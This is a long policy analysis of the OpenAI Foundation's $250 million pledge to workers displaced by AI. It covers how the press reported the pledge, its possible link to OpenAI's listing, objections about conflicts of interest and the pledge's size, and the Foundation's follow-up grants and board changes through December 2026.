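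Some reports also called the pledge a first. Soni and Seetharaman wrote that it was "the first such commitment" from the Foundation, which is defensible if "such" means a programme devoted to AI's effects on work and the economy. Even in that sense, the Foundation had made smaller efforts before. Part of the $40.5 million it awarded in December 2025 went to groups that train young people for technology jobs, Bloomberg Government reported at the time.

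The trade site Allwork.Space republished the Reuters text under a new introduction. In Allwork.Space's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Arm Pledges $250 Million To Help Workers Navigate AI Job Disruption* (2026), the pledge became the Foundation's "first major funding commitment", which is wrong. The Foundation had already made or announced these commitments:

| Date | Commitment |
|---|---|
| September 2025 | $50 million for community organisations (the People-First AI Fund) |
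| October 2025 | $25 billion for health and AI resilience, with no timetable |
| March 2026 | At least $1 billion over the following year, in four categories that included jobs |
| April 2026 | The first $100 million of grants in life sciences |

The OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* gives the first date. Zaremba's *Resilience in the age of AI*, which he published on 1 June to introduce the Foundation's next programme, mentions the April grants. The life-science grants were smaller than the $250 million pledge but further along, since the Foundation had announced them as grants, while in May it had not yet named any recipients for the pledge.

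Readers who mistake the pledge for the Foundation's first big commitment have no reason to ask whether the $250 million is part of the $1 billion promised in March.

### Whether anyone tied the pledge to the listing

It is hard to find coverage from late May or June that explicitly describes the pledge as preparation for OpenAI's listing. These four outlets differed in how much they told readers about the circumstances:

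| Outlet | Job losses | The Foundation's stake | The listing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters | Block and Standard Chartered | 26%, worth $130 billion in 2025 | Not mentioned |
| PYMNTS | Job cuts in general, and Altman's Sydney remarks | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| The American Bazaar | A general debate about jobs | Not mentioned | A link to another article |
| The Deep View | Forecasts of upheaval in the job market | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

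The link in The American Bazaar's report on the pledge led to the site's own 24 May article about what could go wrong with a "Mega IPO" for OpenAI and Anthropic. Readers could therefore see that a listing was expected, but the site did not connect it to the pledge.

The Deep View came closest to discussing a motive. It called the pledge "good PR" that could ease growing hostility to AI by putting OpenAI "on the side of the people". It also pointed out that a weak economy would make OpenAI's services harder to sell, and that spreading the gains from AI was part of the company's stated mission. The newsletter didn't connect these reasons to the IPO, and all of them would apply if OpenAI had no plans to list, although easing public hostility would also matter to investors in a listed company.

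Journalists did link other OpenAI news to the listing. On 19 June, Dina (2026), in *OpenAI hires Trump's AI architect and Google's Shazeer*, reported for The Next Web that "Ahead of its IPO" the company had hired Dean Ball, the architect of President Trump's AI Action Plan, to lead a new policy team. By then OpenAI had confirmed that it had submitted a draft registration, whereas on 27 May reporters had only accounts from unnamed people. Ball was also joining the company that would sell the shares, while the pledge came from a charity. Even "ahead of" gives only the timing of the hire, not OpenAI's reason for it.

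The OpenAI Foundation had already said in March that it intended to put "substantial resources" into its work on jobs. This is the strongest evidence against a link, and it rules out the simplest suspicion, that the Foundation came up with a jobs programme in the seven days after the news of 20 May.

The March promise doesn't rule out the possibility that plans to go public influenced the pledge. When OpenAI restructured in the autumn of 2025, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was already discussing reports that it hoped to list at a valuation of $1 trillion, in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*. The Foundation could have chosen jobs as a category in March with a listing in mind. It could also have planned the programme for other reasons and then picked the size or date of the announcement to suit the company.

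How surprising is the date itself? Suppose the Foundation was equally likely to publish its plans on any of the 91 days from April to June. The chance that it would do so from 20 to 27 May, within a week after the listing reports, was:

8 ÷ 91 ≈ 9%

That looks a little suspicious. But people would have had much the same suspicion if the Foundation had made the pledge shortly before those reports, or close to 8 June, when OpenAI disclosed its filing. Counting every day within a week of either date gives:

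30 ÷ 91 ≈ 33%

A coincidence with a one-in-three chance of happening needs no special explanation. OpenAI also raises money so often that many dates are close to an event investors care about. The March promise, for example, came about a week before the company closed its $122 billion funding round.

The Foundation's announcements that spring fit an ordinary launch schedule fairly well. It announced life-science grants in April, the economic programme on 27 May and the resilience programme on 1 June. According to Heath, the resilience programme covers biosecurity, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models and AI's effects on children. But a company that wanted good publicity before a listing might also like its charity to launch several programmes in quick succession. Telling the two explanations apart would require evidence of who set the dates and what they discussed, such as board minutes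 or messages between the Foundation and the company's listing advisers, and the news reports contain none.

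## The objection that OpenAI is paying for disruption it causes

OpenAI sells technology that may put people out of work, and a charity run mostly by OpenAI's own directors decides how much help they get. In the months after 27 May, union leaders, legislators and economists argued about who should pay for AI's effects on workers, but hardly any of them seem to have publicly mentioned the $250 million pledge. Scutari (2026), in *Can Funders Have Low-Income Workers’ Backs in the AI Age?*, interviewed Don Howard of the James Irvine Foundation, who had called the OpenAI Foundation's first grants embarrassingly small. Howard spoke at length about AI and low-paid workers and criticised the OpenAI Foundation's board, but didn't mention its new programme for workers.

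The fullest response came from SiliconSnark, a satirical technology site, the day after the announcement. *OpenAI Just Budgeted $250 Million for the "Oops, We Automated Your Job" Fund* (2026) is much kinder than its title suggests, and concludes that the pledge is "worth taking seriously without treating it as absolution". It touches on most of the objections below. The others come from people who were criticising the Foundation in general, or who wanted the law to make AI companies pay.

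### A gift or an obligation

The Foundation chose the size of its pledge and will choose who receives the money, and people who lose their jobs to ChatGPT have no claim on it. By contrast, when a factory poisons a river, a court or legislature can decide what it owes. Farmers downstream can sue for damages based on their losses, or the legislature can tax each tonne of waste.

Supporters of a compulsory levy made this point about AI companies in September. Senator Mark Kelly's *Kelly Introduces Bill to Make Sure Big Tech Pays Fair Share* (2026) describes a federal trust fund for workers, which the companies that benefit most from AI would have to pay into. Al Sharpton, the civil-rights leader, wrote that these companies "have an obligation to the workers that technology displaces", in an endorsement collected in Kelly's *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026). The presidents of two large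 unions, the Teamsters and the American Federation of Teachers, also backed the bill.

The comparison with pollution is weaker than it looks, because the law doesn't treat competition from a new technology as a wrong. Spreadsheet makers, for example, didn't legally owe bookkeepers anything. Until Congress passes something like Kelly's bill, the alternative to a voluntary payment is usually no payment.

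OpenAI's share of the damage would also be hard to work out. The employer decides on a layoff, and it may be using a competitor's model or have wanted to cut jobs anyway, as Block probably did. The Foundation avoids this problem by offering to help with AI's effects in general, so its money could reach someone whose employer replaced them with Anthropic's Claude.

A better version of the objection is that OpenAI isn't really paying. The Foundation's shares already belonged to a charity that exists to benefit humanity, so the money had to go to some public purpose in any case. Suppose Congress took $250 million from OpenAI instead, and the Foundation owned 22% of the company. The cost to each group of owners would be roughly:

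| | Foundation | All other shareholders |
|---|---|---|
| A $250 million levy on OpenAI | $55 million | $195 million |
| The Foundation's pledge | $250 million | Nothing |

Microsoft, OpenAI's employees and its other investors contribute nothing to the pledge, although they own most of the company and will get most of the profit from selling automation. Anthropic's shareholders do bear the cost of a similar promise, because the company itself committed an initial $200 million on 10 June to research on AI's economic effects (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic pledges $200 million to research AI's economic impact*). If the aim is to make those who profit from AI pay for its effects, a commitment from OpenAI itself would do that better than one from its Foundation.

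Howard wants California to require OpenAI, as part of its listing, to create a truly independent institution with its own governance. This would change who chooses the grants, but the money would still come from the charity's share. A levy would make the other owners pay too, and the amount would no longer be voluntary.

Some people reject the premise that AI companies owe workers anything. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, called Senator Sanders's plan for public ownership a "stupidity tax" (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'*). Sacks thought that AI leaders had damaged public trust by predicting massive job losses, predictions they were now walking back. On that view, the pledge could damage trust further by appearing to confirm a harm that nobody has measured well. However, a third of the headings in the Foundation's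 programme are about measuring that harm.

OpenAI's lobbying would be good evidence on whether the pledge is a way of avoiding a bigger bill. If the company supports a compulsory levy, or at least doesn't fight one, that accusation becomes much weaker. The Foundation could also give up some of its discretion. Siddarth and Zaremba suggest that governments consider contribution rules that respond to displacement, and the Foundation could adopt one itself, for example by promising a fixed sum for every job lost above some threshold in an official statistic.

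### Taylor's defence of the link with OpenAI's success

The Foundation gets richer as OpenAI sells more automation. SiliconSnark joked that "the fire extinguisher has cap table exposure" (a cap table lists a company's owners). If the Foundation holds 22% of OpenAI, each $1 billion rise in the company's value adds $220 million to its stake, nearly as much as the $250 million it has pledged to workers.

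OpenAI valued the Foundation's stake at about $130 billion in late October 2025 and at over $180 billion in late February 2026. The stake grew by an average of about $400 million a day, which equals the $250 million pledge every fifteen hours. Directors who consider only those figures have little reason to want employers to adopt AI more slowly, even if slower adoption would help workers more than any grant.

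Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, regards the link between OpenAI's success and the nonprofit's funds as the structure's main advantage. The more OpenAI succeeds, he wrote in October 2025, "the more the nonprofit's equity stake will be worth", and the nonprofit will use that stake to fund its philanthropy. The Chronicle of Philanthropy quoted the passage in January as OpenAI's answer to critics who saw the link as a flaw.

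Taylor has a stronger case than critics usually acknowledge. The Foundation, a charity with a duty to humanity, already owns more than a fifth of OpenAI, which entitles it to the same share of whatever the company earns for its shareholders. That claim on future profits is about as large as the federal government's 21% corporate tax, which OpenAI would still owe.

The weak point is the step from owning shares to making grants. The Foundation's spending in a year depends on three numbers:

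yearly grants = payout rate × Foundation's fraction of OpenAI × value of OpenAI

OpenAI's success raises only the value of the Foundation's stake, while the Foundation's board sets the payout rate. If the Foundation spent all $250 million in one year, the payout rate for this programme would be about 0.13% of a $190 billion stake. If OpenAI then doubled in value and the board halved the rate, workers would get the same amount. Taylor's argument shows that the Foundation will be able to give more if OpenAI does well, but workers need to know whether the Foundation will actually do so.

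The Rockefeller Foundation's wealth also came from a controversial business, Standard Oil. In April it put $100 million over three years into helping American workers adapt to changes in the labour market, according to Axios' *Rockefeller Foundation's $100M jobs bet targets AI disruption* (2026). Few people would expect its jobs programme to favour oil companies, because it diversified its investments long ago and doesn't run an oil company. This suggests that the origin of the OpenAI Foundation's money matters less than the fact that the Foundation still depends on one company, which it also controls.

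Altman also has a conflict because his two jobs have different aims. As chief executive he is supposed to sell AI to employers, and as a director of the Foundation he helps decide what to do for people whose employers bought it. The conflict is not simply about directors enriching themselves. Inside Philanthropy's *12 People to Know at the OpenAI Foundation* (2026) reports that Altman has no shares in OpenAI and that his fortune is in some 400 other companies.

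Critics and defenders could learn a lot from the Foundation's choice of grantees, especially whether any of them could reduce OpenAI's sales. On 1 October, under another programme, the Foundation announced $50 million in unrestricted grants to 163 community nonprofits. OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) promises that they can use any AI tool, or none. This is only mildly encouraging, because a local newspaper that chose a competitor's chatbot would barely affect OpenAI's sales.

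A grant to a union that wants to limit how employers use AI would be a much harder test. Howard and Mike Kubzansky of the Omidyar Network, another grantmaker, called for that kind of funding in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *In the Face-Off Against AI, Funders Need to Have Workers’ Backs* (2025). They argued that AI at work is mainly a question of power, so retraining people after they lose their jobs is not enough. Only 39% of unionised workers and 34% of other workers believed they could control the future of digital technology in their workplaces. Siddarth and Zaremba's aim of giving workers "agency over AI deployment" would cover such a grant, if the Foundation chose to make one.

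### Research on the funder's own effects

The Foundation has a financial interest in the results of the measurement it plans to fund, because bad news about jobs could lower the value of its stake. SiliconSnark asked what happens when companies that fund research "also dislike the policy conclusion".

A funder can influence research without asking anyone to falsify a result, by choosing the questions, supporting economists who already tend to be optimistic, or declining to renew a grant. Stephen Kinsella, an economist at the University of Limerick, argues that organisations such as OpenAI and Anthropic can now fund economics on the scale of established public programmes or far above it. According to Tax Research UK's *Who will fund the economic heretics* (2026), he expects AI wealth to create institutions that gather talent and help set the field's agenda. Economists could still study other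 subjects, but might have trouble finding a paid position.

Researchers can also depend on companies for data. ProMarket, a publication based at the University of Chicago, reports that economists may try to stay on good terms with companies that hold private datasets, which, in the economist Luigi Zingales's words, "can make a researcher's career". OpenAI's records of how people use its products at work are an extreme case. A researcher with a Foundation grant might reasonably worry that an unwelcome paper would make it harder to get data from the company.

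OpenAI's economic research had already drawn complaints before the pledge. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* relays a report in *WIRED* that the company had become "more guarded" about publishing negative findings, such as data on jobs that AI might replace. At least two employees reportedly left over this, including Tom Cunningham, who went to METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

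OpenAI denied suppressing research, and a spokesman said it had expanded its economic work since hiring its first chief economist, Aaron Chatterji. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* also quotes Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, who wrote that OpenAI shouldn't avoid hard subjects, but that as "an actor in the world" it was expected to "take agency for the outcomes". This could mean that OpenAI should work on solutions as well as describe problems. It could also mean, more or less as the critics alleged, that staff should think about the consequences for OpenAI before they publish.

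These complaints concern employees of the company, whereas the Foundation says it will mostly fund outside organisations. A tenured outside economist can publish an unfavourable result more easily than an employee can. But the boards of the company and the Foundation overlap so much that the complaints are still relevant.

Economists badly need better data, which is a practical reason to take the money anyway. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in July that more than 200 economists, including 16 Nobel laureates, had signed the statement "We Must Act Now". Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia, one of the organisers, said "We are driving in the fog". The chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic also signed.

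People at AI companies argue that they can help because they are close to the technology. Jack Clark, who runs Anthropic's internal think tank, said in May that its research helps "produce better data for the world" even when the findings make AI look bad, according to Jewish World Review's *AI poaching*. Chatterji argued that by publishing quickly, his team could inform decisions while there was still time to make them. Both are defending their own employers' research, so their assurances don't count for much by themselves. They have a point about access, but it is also an argument for giving outsiders the data.

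### Why study taxes on your own company?

The best evidence that the Foundation will tolerate unwelcome findings is its offer to fund work on taxing capital, economic rents and windfall profits. A charity that cared only about the value of its stake would have avoided the subject. If such research helped bring about a tax that lowered OpenAI's value by 10%, the Foundation's stake of about $190 billion would lose $19 billion, or 76 times the pledge. Raising the chance of that tax by one percentage point would cost the Foundation an expected $190 million.

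This deserves some weight, but not too much. Studying a tax doesn't make it law, and Congress already had harsher proposals before it. A company facing a proposal to take half its shares might welcome respectable research on a moderate profits tax. Support for new taxes is also fairly common among AI leaders. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested in June that taxes on "relevant companies" or on capital gains could pay for a universal basic income, as Huamani reported.

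The taxes in the Foundation's announcement would mostly fall on profits and other returns to capital. A windfall tax would take little from OpenAI while it is losing money, though investors would allow for future payments when they valued the shares. The excise tax on AI tokens that Representative Greg Casar supports, which Osmonbekov described in September, would charge for the use of AI models whether or not the company running them made a profit. Siddarth and Zaremba don't mention a tax of that kind, so a Foundation grant to study one would be much better evidence of independence than another paper on sovereign wealth funds.

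Some of the planned research is also easier to trust than the rest. If the Foundation pays for a public survey of employers, anyone can reanalyse the data and dispute the conclusions. A simulation of the future economy depends more on the modeller's assumptions. If laid-off workers in the simulation find new jobs within three months, automation will probably look harmless, but the same model could produce a slump if they take two years. The Foundation can reduce this problem by requiring grantees to publish their code, so that critics can change the assumptions.

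The grant contracts could settle much of the argument if they contain the protections for researchers that the announcement left out. After a few years, one could also check whether Foundation-funded studies find smaller job losses than other studies of the same question. This would be only a partial test, because it would miss the studies that nobody funded.

### Pilots and public decisions

SiliconSnark's strongest criticism was that the Foundation can pay for pilots and bring experts together but "cannot outsource democratic legitimacy to grantmaking". Someone has to decide which workers get help, for how long and at whose expense, and voters can't remove the Foundation's directors if they dislike those decisions.

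Private pilots could delay those decisions. A legislator who doesn't want to vote for a new tax can say it would be sensible to wait for the trial results, and a good trial takes several years. The Foundation has also picked which ideas to test, so when Congress does act, it will have evidence about those ideas. A union with a different proposal and no research budget will be at a disadvantage.

The reply is that Congress wasn't about to decide anything. Gina Raimondo, a former US commerce secretary, said in June that she did not have "a lot of hope for bold action by Congress" over the next few years. She had just launched RAISE US, a nonprofit with more than $500 million for education and training, according to *AI is plowing through the workplace* (Boak, 2026). The OpenAI Foundation is one of its main partners. The nonprofit is starting with Arkansas, Connecticut, Maryland and Utah, and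 Raimondo expects federal lawmakers to copy whatever works there.

Her approach has a long history in American policy and gives elected state officials a say in the decisions. Some people who might have been expected to object have joined the advisory board, including Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, and the economists David Autor, Erik Brynjolfsson and Raj Chetty. Their involvement suggests they think a project can have value even if AI companies support it, though it doesn't mean they approve of the Foundation's pledge.

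Senator Mark Kelly reports that Raimondo also endorsed his bill in September. If private pilots weakened demand for public action, one might expect the head of a group with AI companies as partners to be lukewarm about taxing them. One endorsement proves little, especially of a bill she doesn't expect Congress to pass soon, but it does show that the same person can run pilots and argue for a levy.

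How much pilots can replace government depends on what they are testing. A charity can pay for career advice or a trial of wage-loss insurance, and politicians may be happy to let it carry on. It can't test a windfall tax, because no company would volunteer to pay one. A small trial also can't show how a national scheme would affect wages and prices. Altman gave $14 million of his own money to a study of basic income, according to Inside Philanthropy. Such a study can show what recipients do with the money, but not how a government should raise it for everyone. The risk that the pledge will replace government action is therefore greatest in its direct help to workers, which critics of the pledge's size would most like to expand.

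Companies can also use voluntary offers to head off compulsory payments. In July the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had offered to transfer 5% of its shares to the US government to win the Trump administration's support, according to UNN's *OpenAI пропонує передати адміністрації Трампа 5% акцій* (2026), a Ukrainian news report. At the $852 billion valuation, 5% is worth about $43 billion, or 170 times the pledge. The offer came a month after Sanders proposed taking half. It looks more like bargaining than charity, and it suggests that the threat of legislation could lead OpenAI to give up far more than the Foundation has so far chosen to give.

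Observers could judge whether the Foundation's pilots are helping or delaying public action by looking at what OpenAI's lobbyists tell legislators about them. The Foundation could also agree with a state, before a pilot begins, on what result would lead the state to take it over. Without such an agreement, even a successful pilot can end when its grant does.

### How small the pledge is

Complaints that the Foundation was giving too little began before the pledge. In March a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *USD1 billion is not enough*, argued that the Foundation's plan to give at least $1 billion over the next year fell far short of the more than $7 billion that a 5% payout would require.

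The same argument is more striking when applied to the pledge, which is 0.19% of the stake's October 2025 value. A 5% payout on that value would be 26 times as large:

5% × $130 billion = $6.5 billion

$250 million ÷ $6.5 billion = 3.8%

But the last figure is a little unfair, because a private foundation can meet the 5% rule by giving to any cause, and the pledge is for only one of the Foundation's programmes. The planned $1 billion is a better comparison, but it is still only about 15% of the $6.5 billion, and that share would be lower with a more recent value for the stake.

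Comparisons with the number of workers give very different answers depending on whom one counts:

| If the Foundation divided $250 million equally among | Each would get |
|---|---|
| The 38,579 people in job cuts that employers attributed to AI in May 2026 | About $6,500 |
| The 208,000 people in Goldman's count of AI-attributed layoffs since May 2023 | About $1,200 |
| 25 million people, the most US jobs that Boston Consulting Group thinks could go in five years | $10 |

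The $1,200 would cover perhaps a few weeks' rent. That figure may be too high, since some of the money will go to research and to other countries. If workers received only a third of it, they would get about $400 each. The figure could also be too low, since many of the 208,000 lost their jobs years ago and have presumably found others. The $10 figure is based on an upper estimate that Boak reported. If the worst forecasts came true, no plausible charitable budget could compensate people directly.

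Governments already spend much more than the pledge on helping workers. States get about $3 billion a year under the main federal workforce law for training and job-search help, so the whole pledge would fund about a month of that. Unemployment benefits have lately cost more than $30 billion a year, even without a recession, so the pledge would cover about three days of them.

The pledge is fairly large for a private effort, bigger than Anthropic's $200 million or Rockefeller's $100 million. It is half the size of RAISE US, some of whose money may come from the OpenAI Foundation. Humanity AI, a coalition of other foundations, has $500 million, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Commit $500 Million to Curb AI Developers’ Influence*. The Irvine Foundation recently committed $185 million over seven years to a single programme on low-income workers' power. That is not much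 less than the pledge, though Irvine's assets, in the low billions, are a tiny fraction of the OpenAI Foundation's.

Defenders can point out that the Foundation called the $250 million "initial". SiliconSnark took the word seriously, describing the pledge as "a useful down payment on a much larger invoice". However, a down payment normally comes with a schedule for the rest, and the Foundation hasn't given one. Calling the pledge "initial" will be meaningful if the Foundation makes a second commitment, preferably one that is larger relative to its stake.

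They can also say that the stake isn't cash. Inside Philanthropy describes it as "a single, illiquid stake in a company". This is a fair reason not to spend $6.5 billion in 2026, but it doesn't explain well why the pledge stopped at $250 million, which is small compared with what OpenAI had just raised from investors.

A more convincing reason to start small is that the Foundation had hardly any staff. In June it was still looking for an executive director. A new grantmaker that tried to spend billions on an unfamiliar problem would probably waste a good deal of it, and it would know little about which schemes worked. This argument gets weaker as the Foundation hires people and its first projects produce results.

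The best defence is that research can be worth far more than it costs. If the Foundation's work made $30 billion in annual unemployment benefits 1% more effective, the gain would be $300 million a year, more than the entire pledge. But governments have to act on the results, and Congress still hasn't revived the American wage-insurance scheme, despite evidence that it more than paid for itself.

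## What the Foundation and OpenAI did next (June to December 2026)

Siddarth and Zaremba wrote in May that they expected to announce the pledge's first initiatives "later this year". By the first week of December, the Foundation seems not to have published how much of the $250 million it had committed or paid, or to whom. On 23 November, none of the ten latest posts on its news page, which went back at least to mid-August, was about the pledge. They covered subjects such as speech technology, health data and forecasts for small farmers.

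The OpenAI Foundation's home page suggests that the silence began earlier. On 1 October the page linked to the latest news from each of the Foundation's three main programmes. The life sciences link led to a post from September, and the civil society link to one from August. The link for AI Resilience, which now includes the work on jobs, led to Zaremba's 1 June post introducing the programme.

The Foundation still had almost four weeks left in the year to keep its promise. It may also have signed grants without announcing them, as grantmakers often do while they settle the details, though it did announce other grants in October.

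### Grants with similar aims

Since the pledge, the Foundation has backed other work that might help people whose jobs AI changes, and OpenAI has made a small gift of its own:

| Date in 2026 | Grant | Amount | Counts towards the pledge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 June | RAISE US, for retraining | More than $500 million from all funders | Not stated |
| 1 October | People-First AI Fund, for 163 community nonprofits | $50 million | Not stated |
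| 14 October | Cities Deliver, for city services | $50 million from two foundations | Not stated |
| 16 November | The King's Trust, for young people's AI skills | £1 million | No, the company is paying |

RAISE US, the nonprofit led by Gina Raimondo, fits the pledge best. It launched four weeks after the pledge. Siddarth and Zaremba had promised to support routes into growing sectors, and retraining could provide them. Constantin (2026), in *RAISE US*, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Microsoft were funding the nonprofit. Her article gives $500 million in its headline and $1 billion in its summary, and the larger figure is presumably a target.

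It is unclear how much of this is the Foundation's money, and nobody seems to have published a figure. Constantin named OpenAI as a funder, while Boak's report of the launch named the Foundation as a main partner. If the four funders on Constantin's list had split $500 million equally, each would have given $125 million, half of the $250 million pledge, but they have probably given different amounts.

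The People-First AI Fund, which predates the pledge, moved away from jobs in its second round. Economic opportunity was one of its themes in 2025, but for 2026 the OpenAI Foundation chose community services, arts and culture, and local journalism. The average grant rose by more than half, to about $307,000. Some of the grants could still help people out of work. Many of the service groups want to use AI to explain benefit rules and simplify applications, and Greater Bakersfield Legal Assistance in California is testing it for multilingual materials. Other grants have little to do with work, such as one to a jazz organisation in Nashville that wants to make its concert archive searchable.

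The Rockefeller Foundation and the OpenAI Foundation set up Cities Deliver to fund nonprofits that help city governments use AI. The $50 million program will make between 25 and 100 grants of $500,000 to $2 million each. It aims to reach up to 100 million residents, which would be 50 cents per resident at that maximum.

Cities Deliver has "economic mobility" as one of its four themes and resembles the part of the pledge about helping public agencies deliver services. But the pledge belongs to Zaremba's team, and Anna Makanju, who runs the Foundation's civil-society programme, spoke for Cities Deliver at its launch. The earlier projects it builds on deal with floods, dengue fever and communication with residents. Applications closed on 29 November, so the first grants are unlikely to arrive before 2027.

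If both $50 million programmes counted in full, they would still make up only 40% of the pledge.

The fourth grant comes from OpenAI itself rather than the Foundation. The company is giving £1 million to The King's Trust, a British youth charity, to teach AI skills to up to 25,000 young people over 18 months, with priority for those who are not in work, education or training. That is £40 each if the grant reaches all 25,000. All of OpenAI's shareholders bear this cost, though the sum is tiny. The company also promotes outside policy research separately from the Foundation's programme, such as the Progressive Policy Institute's plan for livelihood insurance.

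### Where the jobs programme went

In March, "jobs and economic impact" was one of four areas that would share the OpenAI Foundation's $1 billion. When the Foundation repeated the $1 billion goal on 20 August, it named three areas, none of them jobs: AI resilience, life sciences, and civil society and philanthropy. The list may have been incomplete, because it began with "including". But the Foundation's examples of work under way were about disease, biological threats and charities, and its home page showed the same three programmes in October.

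The OpenAI Foundation continued the work under AI Resilience. Its advertisement for a head of its economics laboratory, which was online in August, listed "the future of the economy" there alongside biosecurity, cybersecurity, model safety and the effects of AI on children. The advertisement refers to "four programs" but names only three, perhaps because someone removed jobs from the list without changing the number.

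Moving the programme into AI Resilience gave it a leader, which it had lacked in March. The move also made it less clear how much the Foundation has promised in total. Help for workers was a separate category in March, so one could expect the $250 million to come on top of the $25 billion for health and AI resilience. Now the same $250 million can count towards both the $25 billion and the $1 billion. The Foundation hasn't said that it will count the money this way, and $250 million is only 1% of the $25 billion.

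The laboratory is the clearest sign of what the pledge will pay for. Its head can fund projects through grants, fellowships, commissioned research or new staff. The OpenAI Foundation suggests hiring an economist with practical experience, a theorist and an expert in "gradual disempowerment", the idea that people could lose influence little by little as AI takes over work and decisions. Four people at the top of the advertised salary range would cost $2.4 million a year, about 1% of the pledge, so salaries are unlikely to use up much of the money, though the research could.

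In the advertisement, the Foundation asks for experience of "politically sensitive or heavily scrutinized work", so it evidently expects people to argue about the results. The advertisement doesn't mention outside reviewers, which the People-First AI Fund used in 2025. It also doesn't mention helping laid-off workers directly, though the Foundation could assign that job to someone else. As of late November, no post on the news page announced that anyone had taken the role.

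### Progress on the $1 billion

By August the Foundation said it was "well on our way" to the $1 billion but gave no total. Its most senior vacancies included a head of grant operations, who would build the systems to make grants on a larger scale. That vacancy supports the defence that the Foundation started small because it lacked staff, at least for the first few months.

In December, TMTPost reported the first total, $1 billion in grants that the Foundation had approved over eight months but only partly paid. The news brief cites the Foundation's tax filing, but that filing covers 2025 and can't include grants from 2026. The figures may have come from a Foundation spokesperson, whom the brief also cites.

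Eight months before 4 December was early April, shortly after Taylor made the promise. If the report is right, the Foundation approved the full $1 billion almost four months early. Whether that kept the promise depends on what Taylor meant by "invest", because a charity can approve a grant now and pay it over several years. The Foundation's payments were still well short of $1 billion.

A billion dollars in eight months is a rate of $1.5 billion a year, or about 0.8% of a $190 billion stake. At that rate, the Foundation would take around 17 years to reach $25 billion. The rate is higher than Taylor's minimum in March implied, but well below the 5% a year that a private foundation would have to pay out.

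It is hard to tell how much of the $1 billion is for workers. The April grants in life sciences, the second People-First round and Cities Deliver account for at most $200 million. The rest could include much of the pledge or none of it.

The tax filing gave journalists a chance to ask about the pledge, but the coverage focused mostly on the Foundation's wealth. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) covered the assets and the 2025 grants but didn't mention the pledge, and neither did TMTPost. The omission is understandable because the filing covers a year that ended five months before the pledge. The 2026 return should be more useful, since US charities must list their larger domestic grants by recipient. If the Foundation files on the same schedule, that list will be public around the end of 2027.

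### Three new directors

By mid-August, David Vélez, founder of the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince of the American bank BNY had joined what the OpenAI Foundation called "OpenAI's boards". The plural suggests that both men sit on the Foundation's board and the company's.

On 9 September the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, a researcher who works on keeping advanced AI under human control. He also joined the Foundation's safety committee. Christiano led that research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. He advises the US government's AI testing centre, where he will stay out of all matters involving OpenAI and all evaluations of AI models.

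Christiano attends the company's board meetings only as a non-voting observer. His appointment, about seven weeks before the deadline, therefore seems to meet the states' condition that a second director serve only on the Foundation's board. But if Vélez and Vince joined both boards and nobody left, nine of the Foundation's eleven directors (82%) now also sit on the company's board and have a duty to both organisations, compared with seven of eight (88%) at the restructuring.

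In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) gave safety as his reason for joining. He sees a meaningful risk that people will lose control of AI "in the very near term" and thinks the industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to reduce it enough. He also wrote that joining did not mean he endorsed OpenAI's safety practices. Nobody can yet judge the pledge by the standard he proposed for AI developers, which is behaviour and results that outsiders can verify.

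In his statement, Christiano cites OpenAI's prediction that AI might be able to fully automate AI research within 18 months, though his own estimate ranges from several months to several years. Automating AI research could speed up the automation of other work, such as payroll and customer service. The study behind the case for wage-loss insurance followed people for four years. If OpenAI's prediction is even roughly right, a pilot of similar length that starts in 2027 might report its results after the disruption it was meant to prepare for.

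### The listing moves to 2027

On 25 June, the day RAISE US launched, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI might delay its IPO until 2027. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Weighs Delay of IPO as Tech Stock Volatility Rattles Advisers* (2026) attributed this to the recent volatility of technology shares. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn*, put more emphasis on Altman, who was reportedly holding out for a valuation of $1 trillion, about 17% more than in March. The two explanations are compatible, since a record price is harder to get in a volatile market. The news also hurt the banks and SoftBank, one of OpenAI's biggest investors.

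By September, OpenAI was seeking private funding at a valuation above the one Altman had reportedly wanted. TMTPost's *OpenAI 考虑 1.2 万亿美元融资，拟将首次公开募股推迟至 2027 年*, a Chinese report of 16 September, put the valuation under discussion at $1.2 trillion. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) describes a September plan to raise $30 billion at $1.4 trillion or more. OpenAI may have raised its target during the month, or the sources may have known of different proposals.

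Investors were less enthusiastic than OpenAI had expected, and it lowered both targets. By 1 December it wanted to raise no more than $20 billion, at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, and expected to list in the first half of 2027. Radar Digital's *OpenAI struggles to raise US$ 20 billion and postpones IPO* (2026) reports that OpenAI had raised about $11 billion so far and that its operating losses were nearly 24 times Anthropic's.

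The worker programmes haven't appeared so far, which slightly supports the suspicion that the Foundation timed its pledge to help the listing. In May, OpenAI hoped to sell shares as early as September, so programmes announced "later this year" might have come close to the sale. Once the listing slipped, any such reason to hurry disappeared. But a new charity with more than 20 vacancies could easily be late for ordinary reasons. A burst of grants to workers in the weeks before a 2027 listing would be stronger evidence.

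### Raising cash without a listing

The postponement makes little difference to the first $250 million. Even if OpenAI had listed in September 2026, existing shareholders would usually have had to wait about six months to sell, until around March 2027, near the end of the year Taylor gave himself for the $1 billion. The Foundation needed another source of cash for its early grants either way.

The Foundation has reportedly paid out several hundred million dollars without a listing, so it seems able to fund payments without a public market. The lack of one is therefore a poor excuse for paying the pledge late.

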